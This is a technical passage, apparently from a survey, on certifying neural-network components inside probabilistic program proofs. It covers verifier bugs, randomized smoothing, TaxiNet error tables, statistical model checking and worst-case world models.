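Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The counts range from 1 for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate, an early prototype with a bug in its counterexample output. These counts mix false claims with badly reported ones, so they overstate the number of false proofs. Some tools also have modes that do not produce proofs. SobolBox can report that a property holds from sampling and optimisation, and its author describes such results as unsound. NNV and n2v include methods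 with only probabilistic guarantees. The developers of Vibecheck, the runner-up, had an AI model write it over two months. It has no recorded errors, but anyone using its answers as premises has little reason to trust the code itself.

Checkable proofs would make that trust unnecessary. In the tiny network, a counterexample with x ≥ 0 would have to satisfy x ≤ 1 and 1.5 ≤ x, and adding the two inequalities gives 1.5 ≤ 1. By the Farkas lemma, one can derive such a contradiction from any unsolvable system of linear inequalities by multiplying the inequalities by suitable non-negative numbers and adding them. A verifier can therefore output its tree of cases with the multipliers for each case, and a much simpler program can check them. Komendantskaya describes how Marabou came to produce such proofs. The first checker was a C++ program that had not been proved correct. Desmartin and colleagues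 then wrote one in Imandra that uses exact arithmetic, and proved it correct.

Independent checking of verifiers' results is not yet standard practice. Vehicle's Agda export does not recheck the verifier's result, and only uses a stored hash to confirm that the network file has not changed since verification. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proof output a longer-term goal for the competition. Verifiers with probabilistic guarantees are further behind, because a checker for their results would need formalised probability theory as well as linear arithmetic. Komendantskaya suggests building one in Rocq's Mathematical Components library.

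## Randomized smoothing certificates inside a larger proof

The verifiers discussed so far analyse a network's weights, which takes too long for large networks. Randomized smoothing only needs to run the network, so it works for any size and architecture. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used it to certify classifiers for full-resolution ImageNet photographs, which no other certified defence could handle at the time. However, the certificate applies to a new classifier built from the network, and it has a small probability of being false because it comes from random sampling.

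### From noisy copies to a radius

Suppose the vehicle's network, net, classifies camera images into half-metre bands of lateral position. The smoothed classifier, smooth, maps an image x to the label smooth(x) that net is most likely to return when we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value of x.

Let p be the probability that net returns the label c on a noisy copy of x, and suppose p is above one half. Moving x slightly also moves the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, so the probability of c cannot change much. In the worst case, the boundary between c and the other labels is a flat plane perpendicular to the move. After a move of length d towards that plane, the probability of c is

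```
Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )
```

where Φ(z) is now the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below z, not a precondition, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The result stays above one half as long as d is less than

```
R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)
```

so smooth returns c everywhere within distance R of x. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, R is 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone cannot justify a larger radius.

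Distance here is Euclidean, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A distance of 1 is enough to change 1,000 values by 8 brightness levels each. A Euclidean ball suits sensor noise better than a box does. Noise of two brightness levels per value moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.43, and *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) reports a smoothed classifier with a certified accuracy of 60% at radius 0.5. The same noise moves an ImageNet-sized image by 3.04, and the certified accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers was only 12% at radius 3.

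For a neural network, p has to be estimated. The procedure CERTIFY draws 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label c. It then draws n fresh copies, usually 100,000, and computes a lower confidence bound on p from the number that receive label c. This bound exceeds the true p with probability at most δ. If the bound is above one half, CERTIFY returns c and the radius the formula gives for the bound, and otherwise it abstains.

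### Three different probabilities

The value of p describes how net responds to noise around one image, so p = 0.99 does not mean that the classifier errs on 1% of images. At p = 0.51, smooth returns the same label as at p = 0.99, but with a smaller radius.

δ is the probability that the noise samples give a misleadingly high count. Cohen and colleagues set it to 0.001 in most experiments. It has nothing to do with which images the camera delivers.

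Only figures such as the certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 involve a distribution over images. This figure is the share of test images for which CERTIFY returned the correct label and a radius of at least 0.5. An error level ε for the vehicle's network would have to come from a similar measurement.

### Certification as a randomized program

For the test images in the first section, δ could not be a failure index, because the tester drew them before the vehicle moved. If the vehicle runs CERTIFY on each live image, however, the noise draws are lines of the program, and δ is an ordinary index:

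```
⊢_δ   (c, R) ← certify(o)  :  true  ⟹  c = abstain, or

smooth(x) = c whenever ‖x − o‖ < R
```

The precondition is "true", so the triple holds for every image, foggy or clear, and needs no assumption about how the loop produced it. Few guarantees about learned components fit aHL this well. The first 100 draws add nothing to the failure probability bound, because the confidence bound is valid for whichever label they suggest. The next n draws add δ by the random-draw rule, which uses the confidence bound as its axiom. The remaining steps are deterministic, and their postcondition follows from the radius theorem.

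Sampling failures therefore behave like the hardware faults in the first section. A second run on the same image draws new noise. If two runs return the same label and the program keeps the smaller radius, the result is false with probability at most δ².

The index is also cheap to reduce. In the best case all n copies receive the same label, and the lower bound on p is δ^(1/n). For n = 100,000 this gives:

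| δ per decision | Largest possible radius | Union bound over 1,000 decisions | Union bound over 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.81σ | 1 (vacuous) | 1 (vacuous) |
| 1 in a million | 3.64σ | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 5 in 10 million | 3.62σ | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| 1 in a billion | 3.53σ | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |

The usual δ is too large for a long run, but reducing it a thousandfold shrinks the radius by less than 5% when all the copies agree. When only 99% agree, the same reduction shrinks the radius from 2.29σ to 2.27σ. The δ in the third row matches the network's share of the vehicle's failure budget. Certifying an error level ε that low took 9.2 million test images, but reducing δ takes no additional samples.

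Time is the larger obstacle. Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, but the vehicle has only a tenth of a second.

### What the loop can use

The postcondition is about smooth, which no program can run, because its definition involves exact probabilities. This is harmless if the program certifies the live image, since the triple already links the returned label to smooth(o). To save time, however, engineers might certify some images in advance and use a cheaper procedure, PREDICT, on the road. PREDICT takes a vote among perhaps 1,000 noisy copies and abstains if the result is close:

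```
⊢_δ   c ← predict(o)  :  true  ⟹  c = abstain  or  c = smooth(o)
```

For an image inside a ball certified in advance, the smoothed classifier returns the certified label or abstains, except with probability δ. The index does not include the probability that the earlier certificate's confidence bound fails.

The certificate does not limit how often PREDICT abstains. With p = 0.99 at the centre of the ball, the winning label may get only 88% of the votes halfway to the edge and 55% at 95% of the radius. In that last case, PREDICT with 1,000 copies and δ = 0.001 would abstain in about two out of three runs. Cohen and colleagues point out that an adversary could exploit this, and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the label wins by a margin.

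On ordinary ImageNet photographs, PREDICT abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Even at 1%, a run of 10,000 steps would contain about 100 abstentions, so the proof cannot count them as failures. The program needs a branch to handle them, and the conditional rule requires a proof that this branch also keeps the vehicle in its lane. Successive camera images resemble each other, so many abstentions may occur in a row, and briefly holding the last steering angle may not be enough.

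As with the run-time guard in the previous section, a stable prediction can still be wrong, so the proof also needs an error rate for smooth on clean images from every state the loop can reach. More noise allows larger radii but tends to raise this error rate. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, accuracy on clean images was 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.

### Noise on a real computer

The axiom for the noise draws assumes exact Gaussian noise, but computers round their results. Voráček and Hein showed that this can make a certificate badly wrong. Their example function checks whether (x − a) + a equals x, with a = 210/255. In exact arithmetic the check always succeeds. In floating-point arithmetic, it succeeds for practically every x produced by adding noise to a, but for only 46% of those produced by adding noise to 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the standard procedure certifies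 a radius of 1.26 around a, although the smoothed function gives a different label at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

The trick also works on images. One classifier built this way has a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, yet every image has an adversarial example within distance 1. Rounding made almost no difference on the ordinary networks tested. But a premise has to hold for the network actually used, and nobody has proved that rounding is harmless for ordinary networks.

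Their repair rounds noisy pixels to whole brightness levels before they reach the network. It draws the rounded values directly with precisely computed probabilities and fair coin flips. All draws then come from finite sets, which suits discrete logics such as aHL and Eris. With 64 flips per value, the probability that any value in 100,000 ImageNet-sized samples is wrong is at most about 4 in a million. This exceeds the failure probability allotted to the network per step, but the program can detect the doubtful samples and count them against the label, so the index remains δ.

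The repair raises the time per CIFAR-10 image only from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds if the program draws the noise once and reuses it for all images. Voráček and Hein note that the certificates remain valid, although their failures are no longer independent. Reusing the noise works for a fixed test set but not in a closed loop, where earlier answers depend on the noise and influence which images come next. The stored noise is also part of the program's memory, and once it is fixed, CERTIFY is deterministic and fails with probability 0 or 1. The vehicle therefore needs fresh noise at every step, which raises the time to 31.70 seconds per image in Voráček and Hein's implementation.

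A proof that uses a smoothing certificate also assumes that the random number generator is sound. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes an attack on smoothing that alters one bit in every 64 inside the generator. NIST's randomness tests, run with default parameters, failed to detect it. Rounding errors can also invalidate certificates that don't rely on sampling. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found adversarial examples inside the certified radii of linear models and of a network checked by a prominent verifier. They propose interval arithmetic with controlled rounding as a defence.

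### Certificates for a whole run

A proof that relies on a separate certificate for every image fails if one is missing. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the outcome of the whole run instead. Their agent adds noise to each observation once and acts on the result, without taking a vote over many noisy copies. An adversary may disturb every observation and choose each disturbance after seeing everything that has happened so far. The only limit is a total budget B, which requires the squares of the disturbances' lengths to add up to at most B².

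The ordinary smoothing theorem does not cover this adversary, because the later disturbances can depend on earlier noise, so the observations no longer follow a shifted Gaussian. Kumar and colleagues proved that the worst case is nevertheless simple: the adversary does best by spending its whole budget on one coordinate of the first observation. For the vehicle, their theorem gives a proof rule:

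```
if      ⊢_β    undisturbed run            :  safe(s) ⟹ ok
then    ⊢_β'   run with total budget B    :  safe(s) ⟹ ok

        where   β' = Φ( Φ⁻¹(β) + B/σ )
```

If the undisturbed run fails with probability at most 1%, a budget of σ/2 raises the bound to 3.4%, and a budget of σ raises it to 9.2%. Both triples describe the program that actually runs, so there is no longer a gap between smooth and its sampled version. But the network now has to do well on single noisy copies, because this agent acts on each error, whereas a majority vote tolerates a 1% error rate among the copies.

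The budget also allows little disturbance per step in long runs. A disturbance of length r at each of T steps uses r√T of the budget. Over 10,000 steps, a total budget of σ/2 allows only 0.005σ per step, whereas a separate certificate for each image can allow more than 3σ every time. Kumar and colleagues report that their certificates do not scale with the length of the game, but they obtained useful ones for a single round of the video game Pong, about 100 steps. In Pong and on a pole-balancing task, the guaranteed average reward was higher than what an undefended agent achieved under an actual attack.

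Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, offer three kinds of certificate for agents that take the highest-scoring action. The first averages the scores over noise and gives a radius within which the chosen action stays the same. It requires a known range of scores, so they estimate one from a sample of states and clip any score outside it. The certificate applies to the clipped scores, so the deployed agent has to use those too. The second bounds the mean or a percentile of the total reward, and also weakens with the square root of the run's length. The third searches through every sequence of actions that disturbances could cause and returns the lowest total reward. This is an absolute lower bound, but only in a deterministic environment, so it does not apply to the vehicle, whose world model draws the next state at random.

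Later work improves these bounds without changing their form. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes the lower bound on mean reward directly by optimisation, and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) aims to maximise the certified radius.

### Filtering and faster certificates

Engineers may want to discard noisy copies on which the network is unsure and count votes only among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this can invalidate the radius. If a filter discards 90% of the copies and 90% of the survivors vote for one label, the ordinary formula, applied to the survivors, gives a radius of 1.28σ. But only 9% of all copies survive and receive that label, and the share that survives can change when the image moves. In one of the paper's examples, the formula gives a radius of 0.19,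 although the label changes at a distance of 0.1.

Khilji and colleagues' general repair leaves the filtered classifier unchanged but counts discarded copies in the total. If 9% of all copies get the winning label and 1% get its only rival, the radius is 0.49σ. The repaired procedure may abstain, and it returns a false radius with probability at most δ, so its triple has the same form as the one for CERTIFY. They also extend the method to runs of fixed length in which disturbances depend on the history.

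Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, reduce the number of samples by replacing sampling in the space of images with calculations in a much smaller space of probabilities. They report that certification takes almost ten times less computation, with speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. A program proof that uses this method would have to import their theorem, because the simple argument about counting votes no longer applies.

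Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a test that needs fewer network runs and is calibrated on unlabelled images. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, their method certifies 56% of images with 51 runs each, 50 of them to choose the label. Ordinary smoothing certifies 70% with 2,000 runs. But the new test guarantees only that, on average, at most 5% of all inputs both pass it and have had their label changed by a disturbance. The average is taken over the calibration data as well as the clean input and the noise, so the rate for a particular calibration set can exceed 5%. The guarantee also assumes that the clean inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration images. The precondition can therefore no longer be "true", and the proof again has to show which images the loop produces.

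## A taxiing aircraft's vision network replaced by measured error rates

TaxiNet is a neural network Boeing developed for an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Given a photograph of the taxiway, it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A controller uses these estimates to steer. The lane-keeping vehicle works the same way, and nobody has a formula for the images either system's camera produces. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities, which makes the closed loop small enough for exact calculation.

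### From images to a table

The network outputs two real numbers, so the first step is to divide their ranges into classes. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) uses five classes of 3.2 metres each for positions up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline, and three classes for headings up to 35 degrees to either side. This gives 15 states, plus an error state for everything outside these limits.

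Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the network on 11,108 images and counted how often each true class led to each estimated class. Dividing each count by the total for its true class gives the table. A follow-up from the same group, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), uses a coarser model with three position classes:

| True position class | Estimate 0 | Estimate 1 | Estimate 2 |
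|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.319 | 0.681 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.962 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.398 | 0.602 |

The network is right 96% of the time in class 1 but only 32% of the time in class 0, a difference that an overall accuracy figure would not show.

Let Cam(s) be the distribution of camera images when the aircraft is in state s, and let α(s) be the row of the table for s. The replacement changes the program as follows:

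```
o ~ Cam(s);  est ← net(o)      becomes      est ~ α(s)
```

The network call was deterministic, so a failure index strictly between 0 and 1 was useless for it. The new command is a random draw, and its index can be any value from 0 to 1. In class 1, the draw gives a correct estimate with index 0.038. If an aHL precondition allows all three classes, the proof must use the worst row's index, 0.681. A proof with error credits can use a different amount of credit in each state.

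If the aircraft's dynamics and its controller are deterministic, the probability of moving from state s to state s' is

```
P(s, s')  =  sum of α(s)(y) over all estimates y with dyn(s, ctrl(y)) = s'
```

These probabilities define a Markov chain, a system whose next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. On the chain, the backward recursion for the failure probability F_k averages over a handful of estimates and no longer requires the network's output on every possible image. A model checker such as PRISM can compute the result. Păsăreanu and colleagues checked two properties: that the aircraft stays on the taxiway, and that it never turns too far from the taxiway's direction.

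They also added a run-time guard, which uses local analyses of the network to decide whether to trust its estimate on the current image, and report that it makes the overall system safer. The guard passed 82.1% of the images. The Markov chain uses only how often images pass and how often the estimate is wrong when they do, not what the local analyses prove about the network. The program must also handle the other 17.9%. Suppose it takes a new photograph after each rejection and stops the aircraft after three rejections in a row. If rejections were independent, it would stop the aircraft in 0.179³, or 0.6%, of attempts. But three photographs taken in quick succession look almost the same, so the true figure could be close to 17.9%.

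### What the table assumes

The same problem affects the whole construction. Replacing the camera and the network with a draw from α(s) is exact if the camera draws a fresh image from Cam(s) every time the aircraft is in state s, regardless of what happened before. Errors then depend only on the current true state and, given the states, are independent across steps. The test images for each state must also come from Cam(s).

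None of this holds exactly for a real aircraft. Light and weather conditions, such as the fog in the first section, persist from one step to the next, and the network makes the same mistake when it is given the same image again. Each position class is 3.2 metres wide, and an aircraft drifting slowly along the edge of a class may give the network the same hard images for many steps.

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) built a similar Markov chain in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, and one of their examples shows how much independence matters. A car has to stop for a pedestrian on the pavement. At every step, the perception component labels the pedestrian as "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, as "other object" with probability 2/15, and as "nothing" with probability 3/15. A car that starts at speed 10 stops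 at the right place only if each of the first nine labels is "pedestrian" or "other object" and the tenth is "pedestrian". With independent labels, the probability is

```
(12/15)⁹ × 10/15  =  0.09
```

The paper misplaces the decimal point by one place when it gives this product as 0.895. However, the pedestrian stands still throughout, and if the network returned the same label at every step, the car would stop with probability 10/15, or 0.67. The independence assumption is therefore far too pessimistic here.

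For other designs, assuming independent labels is far too optimistic. If a single correct label in ten steps were enough to stop the car, it would fail to stop once in 59,049 runs with independent labels, but once in three if the same label were repeated at every step. A proof that uses the table as a premise can therefore err in either direction when the assumption fails.

### One table per lighting condition

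Watson and colleagues relax the assumption by building a separate table for each environment condition. For TaxiNet, they split the images into bright and dark. The network estimates the heading class correctly on 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the network classifies 964 bright images correctly and wrongly reports a turn to one particular side on 44. On dark images, the counts are 499 and 621.

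A scenario in their method consists of a condition and a number of steps, here 20. The table below gives the worst-case probability that the aircraft reaches the error state in two consecutive scenarios, if it starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9.

| Lighting in the two scenarios | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| bright, bright | 0.030 |
| bright, dark | 0.323 |
| dark, bright | 0.368 |
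| dark, dark | 0.551 |
| one table for all images | 0.307 |

Using a single table for all images assumes that the lighting is redrawn at random at every step. The resulting index of 0.307 is ten times too high for a bright run and too low for a dark one, so it would be a false premise at night. Watson and colleagues warn that the absolute numbers come from coarse models and should be taken "with a grain of salt".

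Their proof rules resemble those of the logics in the first section. An assertion has a precondition, a scenario, a postcondition and an error bound ε, which serves as the failure index β. As in Ellora, the conditions describe distributions over states. The assertion is true if, from every starting distribution that satisfies the precondition, the system fails with probability at most β and, given that it has not failed, ends in a distribution that satisfies the postcondition.

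In their small example, two states have failure probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and the precondition gives each state a probability of at most 0.7. The worst case is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17, compared with 0.2 in aHL, which has to assume the worse state. (The paper claims 0.15 for this example, but that would require a limit of 0.5 on the first state.)

If several scenarios all preserve the same condition with index β, then any k of them in any order preserve it with index 1 − (1 − β)^k, so the proof doesn't depend on predicting the lighting. For TaxiNet, Watson and colleagues found a condition that both bright and dark scenarios preserve with β = 0.306, which gives a bound of 0.52 after two scenarios and 0.84 after five. If all scenarios are bright, β can be 0.01, which gives a bound of 0.096 after ten scenarios (200 steps).

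The method still assumes that errors are independent within each condition, and an expert has to list the conditions in advance and collect images for each. It has no table for dusk or fog, for example, unless the expert included them. A later section covers certificates used in an environment other than the one they came from.

### How many samples a rate needs

Watson and colleagues also apply their method to a simulated racing car that steers by laser distance readings. For straight pieces of track, they prove a failure probability of exactly 0 over any number of segments. This result should be read with caution because the tables give probability 0 to every estimate that did not occur in testing. The tests used 1,000 readings for each state and kind of track, and an error that never appears in 1,000 independent readings could still have a probability of 0.7%, at a confidence failure δ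 of 0.001. Păsăreanu and colleagues also leave out transitions they did not observe, but they compute confidence intervals for their results, assuming that the images are independent samples from a fixed distribution.

The standard way to get such limits is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Suppose a network makes x errors on n independent test inputs. The upper limit is the largest error rate at which x or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least δ. If the true rate is above the limit, the tester was unlucky in a way that happens with probability at most δ. With no errors at all, the upper limit u follows from the calculation in the first section:

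```
(1 − u)ⁿ = δ        so        u = 1 − δ^(1/n)
```

To certify an error level ε = 0.0001 with δ = 0.001, we need n = ln(0.001) / ln(0.9999), which is 69,075 samples without an error. A two-sided interval would require 76,006 because it splits δ between the upper and lower limits, but a failure index uses only the upper limit. No errors on the 11,108 TaxiNet images would certify an error level of 0.00062. Over 1,000 calls, the union bound on the failure probability would then be 62%.

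If the tester finds one error, certifying the same level takes about 92,300 samples. The tester has to choose the number of samples in advance. If the tester plans for 69,075 samples, finds one error, and then adds about 23,000 more to reach the larger number, a network with an error rate just above 0.0001 has two chances to pass. Its probability of passing is then about 0.0017 instead of 0.001. Allotting half of δ to each stage would fix this.

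Each of the table's many entries has its own interval. Replacing the entries with these intervals turns the Markov chain into an interval MDP, which the next section discusses. The intervals must also all hold at the same time, which is a problem for any proof that takes several certificates from one dataset.

### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking simulates the whole loop many times and counts the failed runs, instead of measuring the network's errors and calculating their consequences. For the vehicle, each run executes the program for T steps and checks whether ok is still true. A Clopper–Pearson limit on the share of failures then bounds the failure probability of the whole program. Because the network receives its inputs in the sequence the loop produces, the result does not require assuming independent errors or taking a union bound over steps.

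Statistical model checking needs a world model that can generate images. Its result holds only for the initial distribution used in the simulations, whereas an aHL triple covers every memory that satisfies its precondition. Watson and colleagues note that the method is also unsuitable when something other than chance determines part of the run, such as an unpredictable order of lighting conditions.

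Some statistical model checking tools produce intervals that contain the true value less often than their reported confidence level implies. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as claimed, whatever that value is. Many tools instead use formulas that assume the sample mean is normally distributed, which is approximately true for large samples but can be badly wrong for rare events.

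The textbook formula for a 95% interval around a measured failure rate q after n runs is

```
q ± 1.96 · √( q(1 − q) / n )
```

If no run fails, q is 0 and the interval has width 0, so the formula gives a failure probability of exactly 0 whether there were ten runs or ten million. A similar effect explains the result of an experiment by Budde and colleagues, in which a large reward occurs once in 1,000 runs and the checker simulates only 500. With probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61, the reward never appears and the interval misses the true average. They found that the supposed 95% interval contained the true average only 39% of the time.

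Their survey covers the default methods of eleven tools. When the user fixes the number of runs, five of the eight tools that support this for probabilities use a sound method. When the user fixes the width of the interval and the tool sets the number of runs, only two of ten use a sound method. Most tools in the second group stop after the first run that makes the interval narrow enough, which favours samples that happen to look precise. Even Clopper–Pearson intervals become unsound with this stopping rule, and UPPAAL SMC combines the two by default. PRISM's simulation mode also has unsound defaults, but these don't affect its exact calculations on Markov chains.

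To find out whether this matters in practice, Budde and colleagues computed expected rewards for 44 benchmark problems, repeating each analysis 5,000 times. With 1,000 runs per analysis and a claimed confidence of 95%, the Gaussian intervals contained the true value less often than claimed on 10 problems, by a statistically significant margin. The stopping rule's intervals fell short on 16 problems, and in the worst case they contained the true value only 72% of the time.

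Sound methods can also use far more samples than necessary. The Okamoto bound, which several tools use, ignores that small rates take fewer samples to estimate within a given margin than rates near one half. With no failures, certifying ε = 0.0001 at δ = 0.001 with its one-sided form would take 345 million samples instead of 69,075. Budde and colleagues therefore recommend Clopper–Pearson for probabilities. When the user requests a certain interval width, their tool MODES calculates in advance how many runs it needs in the worst case. Version 3.1.281 uses Clopper–Pearson by default, while version 3.1.273 uses an interval whose coverage can fall slightly below the stated confidence level when that level is high and the true probability is close to 0 or 1.

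MODES uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality for expected rewards, which include the expected values that weakest preexpectations describe. The inequality bounds the whole distribution of rewards at once, and MODES derives limits on the average from that bound. An upper limit also requires a known maximum reward for a single run. Without one, a rare and enormous reward could always be missing from the sample, so MODES gives only a lower limit.

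### Where the confidence failure goes in a proof

Suppose now that the tester used a sound method. The network passed its test on 69,075 inputs from a distribution D, which certifies ε = 0.0001 with δ = 0.001, and the program will call it 1,000 times. δ can enter the proof in three places, and each leads to a different statement.

The simplest is to leave δ outside the logic. The premise is the triple

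```
⊢_0.0001   (s, o) ~ D; est ← net(o)  :  true  ⟹  good
```

which is either true or false, since the network is fixed. If it is true, the loop rule gives an index of 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 for the run. The conclusion reads "with confidence 99.9% over the test data, the run has index 0.1". The proof may use the premise as often as it likes without any further cost in confidence, because the certificate is either true for all 1,000 calls or false for all of them.

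This confidence describes the test procedure, not the probability that a particular certificate is true. If a company tests 1,000 networks whose error rates are all just above 0.0001, one will pass on average, and every certificate the company issues will be false.

The second way puts the test into the program, so that the program draws the test data and uses the network only if it passes. Let err be the network's true error rate under D, and let "all good" mean that all 1,000 estimates are good:

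```
⊢_0.001   data ~ Dⁿ                      :  true  ⟹  test failed, or err ≤ 0.0001
⊢_0.1     if test passed: 1,000 calls    :  test failed, or err ≤ 0.0001

⟹  test failed, or all good
⊢_0.101   both in sequence               :  true  ⟹  test failed, or all good
```

The first index comes from the random-draw rule, with the Clopper–Pearson limit as its axiom. The sequence rule adds the two indices, which gives a single probability of 0.101 that a network passes the test and then makes an error during the run. This figure suits an organisation that tests and deploys many networks and wants to know how often that happens. It is also correct for the company above, because each of its networks has at most a 0.001 probability of passing. But once the test results are known, 0.101 does not apply to the particular network that passed.

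The sum is slightly larger than necessary. If err is at most 0.0001, the run fails with probability at most 0.1, and if err is greater, the network passes with probability at most 0.001. Only one case can hold, so a proof that treats them separately gives a bound of 0.1.

The third way adds δ to the index of each call. For a single call after a fresh test, this is correct:

```
⊢_0.0011   data ~ Dⁿ; (s, o) ~ D; est ← net(o)  :  true  ⟹  test failed, or good
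```

Adding 0.0011 for each of 1,000 calls gives 1.1, which is useless as a bound because a probability never exceeds 1. The sum counts the chance of one unlucky test 1,000 times. Adding per call would be correct if the program made a new certificate for every call, as it does when it runs the smoothing procedure CERTIFY on each live image. If the program doesn't include the data draw, the index 0.0011 isn't justified even for one call, because the error rate is then a fixed number that could be anything up to 1 if the certificate is false.

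Anyone who has to use the third form can compensate by making δ smaller, which takes fairly few extra samples. For δ = one in a million, the test requires 138,149 samples without an error, twice as many as before, and 1,000 × 0.000101 is again 0.101. By contrast, reducing ε by a factor of ten takes ten times as many samples.

The figures 0.101 and 1.1 both depend on the first section's assumption that, at every call, the network is no more likely to err on its input than on a draw from D. In aHL this must hold from every state the precondition allows, but in Ellora it need only hold on average at each step. The tester must also fix the network before drawing the test data, and retraining it afterwards voids the certificate.

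## A world model learned from data: worst case, prior or set of probabilities

The vehicle proof treats the probabilities in the world model W as exact, but engineers who estimated them from recorded drives know them only approximately. The Clopper–Pearson intervals of the previous section express this uncertainty for a single probability. Because the program draws from W repeatedly, the logic must also specify whether the unknown probability stays the same from one draw to the next.

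Two flips of a coin show how much depends on this. Suppose we know only that the coin's bias, its probability of heads, lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the program fails if the two results differ. If the first flip has bias p and the second has bias q, the failure probability is

```
p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q
```

With a single coin, q equals p and the formula becomes 2p(1 − p), which is 0.48 at both ends of the interval and 0.50 in the middle. If someone may use a different coin for each flip, one bias can be 0.4 and the other 0.6, which raises the upper limit to 0.52. If they also see the first result before picking the second coin, they can follow heads with a coin that favours tails and tails with a coin that favours heads, so that the results differ with probability 0.6.

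A prior, a probability distribution over the unknown bias, gives a single number instead of a range. With a uniform prior on the interval, the average of 2p(1 − p) is 0.4933 if the program draws one bias and uses it for both flips. If it draws a new bias for each flip, each flip comes up heads half the time, and the answer is 0.50.

| Assumption about the bias | Probability that the flips differ |
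|---|---|
| one fixed, unknown bias | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| a separate bias for each flip, both fixed in advance | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| a second bias that may depend on the first result | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| uniform prior, one draw for both flips | 0.4933 |
| uniform prior, a new draw for each flip | 0.50 |

### Choices made by an adversary

In a program, nondeterministic choice means that one of several commands runs and nothing says which, or how often. Kozen's early work on probabilistic programs replaced this kind of choice with random choice. Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan's language pGCL has both, and *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (2017) points out that the combination can express a probability "between" two limits. For the first flip, one would write

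```
x ~ flip(0.4)   or   x ~ flip(0.6)
```

and let an adversary resolve the "or". A pGCL program maps each starting state to a set of distributions over final states. Here the set contains every bias from 0.4 to 0.6, because the adversary may also pick between the two commands at random.

The proof rule extends the weakest preexpectation, the backward calculation from the first section. At a nondeterministic choice, one computes the value of each option and takes the minimum or the maximum. *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* (2023) defines both versions, the demonic and the angelic. The names fit when a high value is good. In the vehicle proof the value is a failure probability, so the adversary takes the maximum:

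```
fail(C₁ or C₂)  =  max( fail(C₁), fail(C₂) )
```

The corresponding aHL rule resembles the one for conditionals. If both options reach Ψ with index β, so does the choice between them. For a world model with a set P(s, a) of possible distributions, the random-draw rule then requires that, under every distribution in the set, the draw violates Ψ with probability at most β.

For the coin, the calculation starts at the second flip. If x is heads, the worst bias is 0.4, and the results differ with probability 0.6. If x is tails, the worst bias is 0.6, and the probability is again 0.6. The average over the first flip is therefore 0.6, whatever the bias of that flip. The rule takes the maximum separately for each value of x, so it assumes an adversary who has seen x.

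*A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024) shows why timing matters with an example in which an adversary guesses the result of a fair coin flip. The adversary can always be right if it guesses after the flip, but is right exactly half the time if it guesses before. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) develops a logic for the weaker, oblivious adversary, which it represents as an infinite list of numbers. Each nondeterministic choice reads the next entry. The list's entries cannot depend on the result of a coin flip, so the limits for the two flips are 0.48 and 0.52.

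An oblivious adversary may still give the two flips different biases. To express a single unknown bias, we can store it in a variable θ that the program reads but never changes:

```
x ~ flip(θ);  y ~ flip(θ)        precondition: 0.4 ≤ θ ≤ 0.6
```

A triple already covers every memory that satisfies its precondition, and so every θ in the interval, which means this program needs no adversary. The preexpectation is 2θ(1 − θ), which is at most 0.50. A proof with error credits gives the same bound, because it can average over the result of the first flip. A proof that applies aHL's rules one flip at a time gives a bound of only 0.60, because the constant index for the second flip must hold for both values of x.

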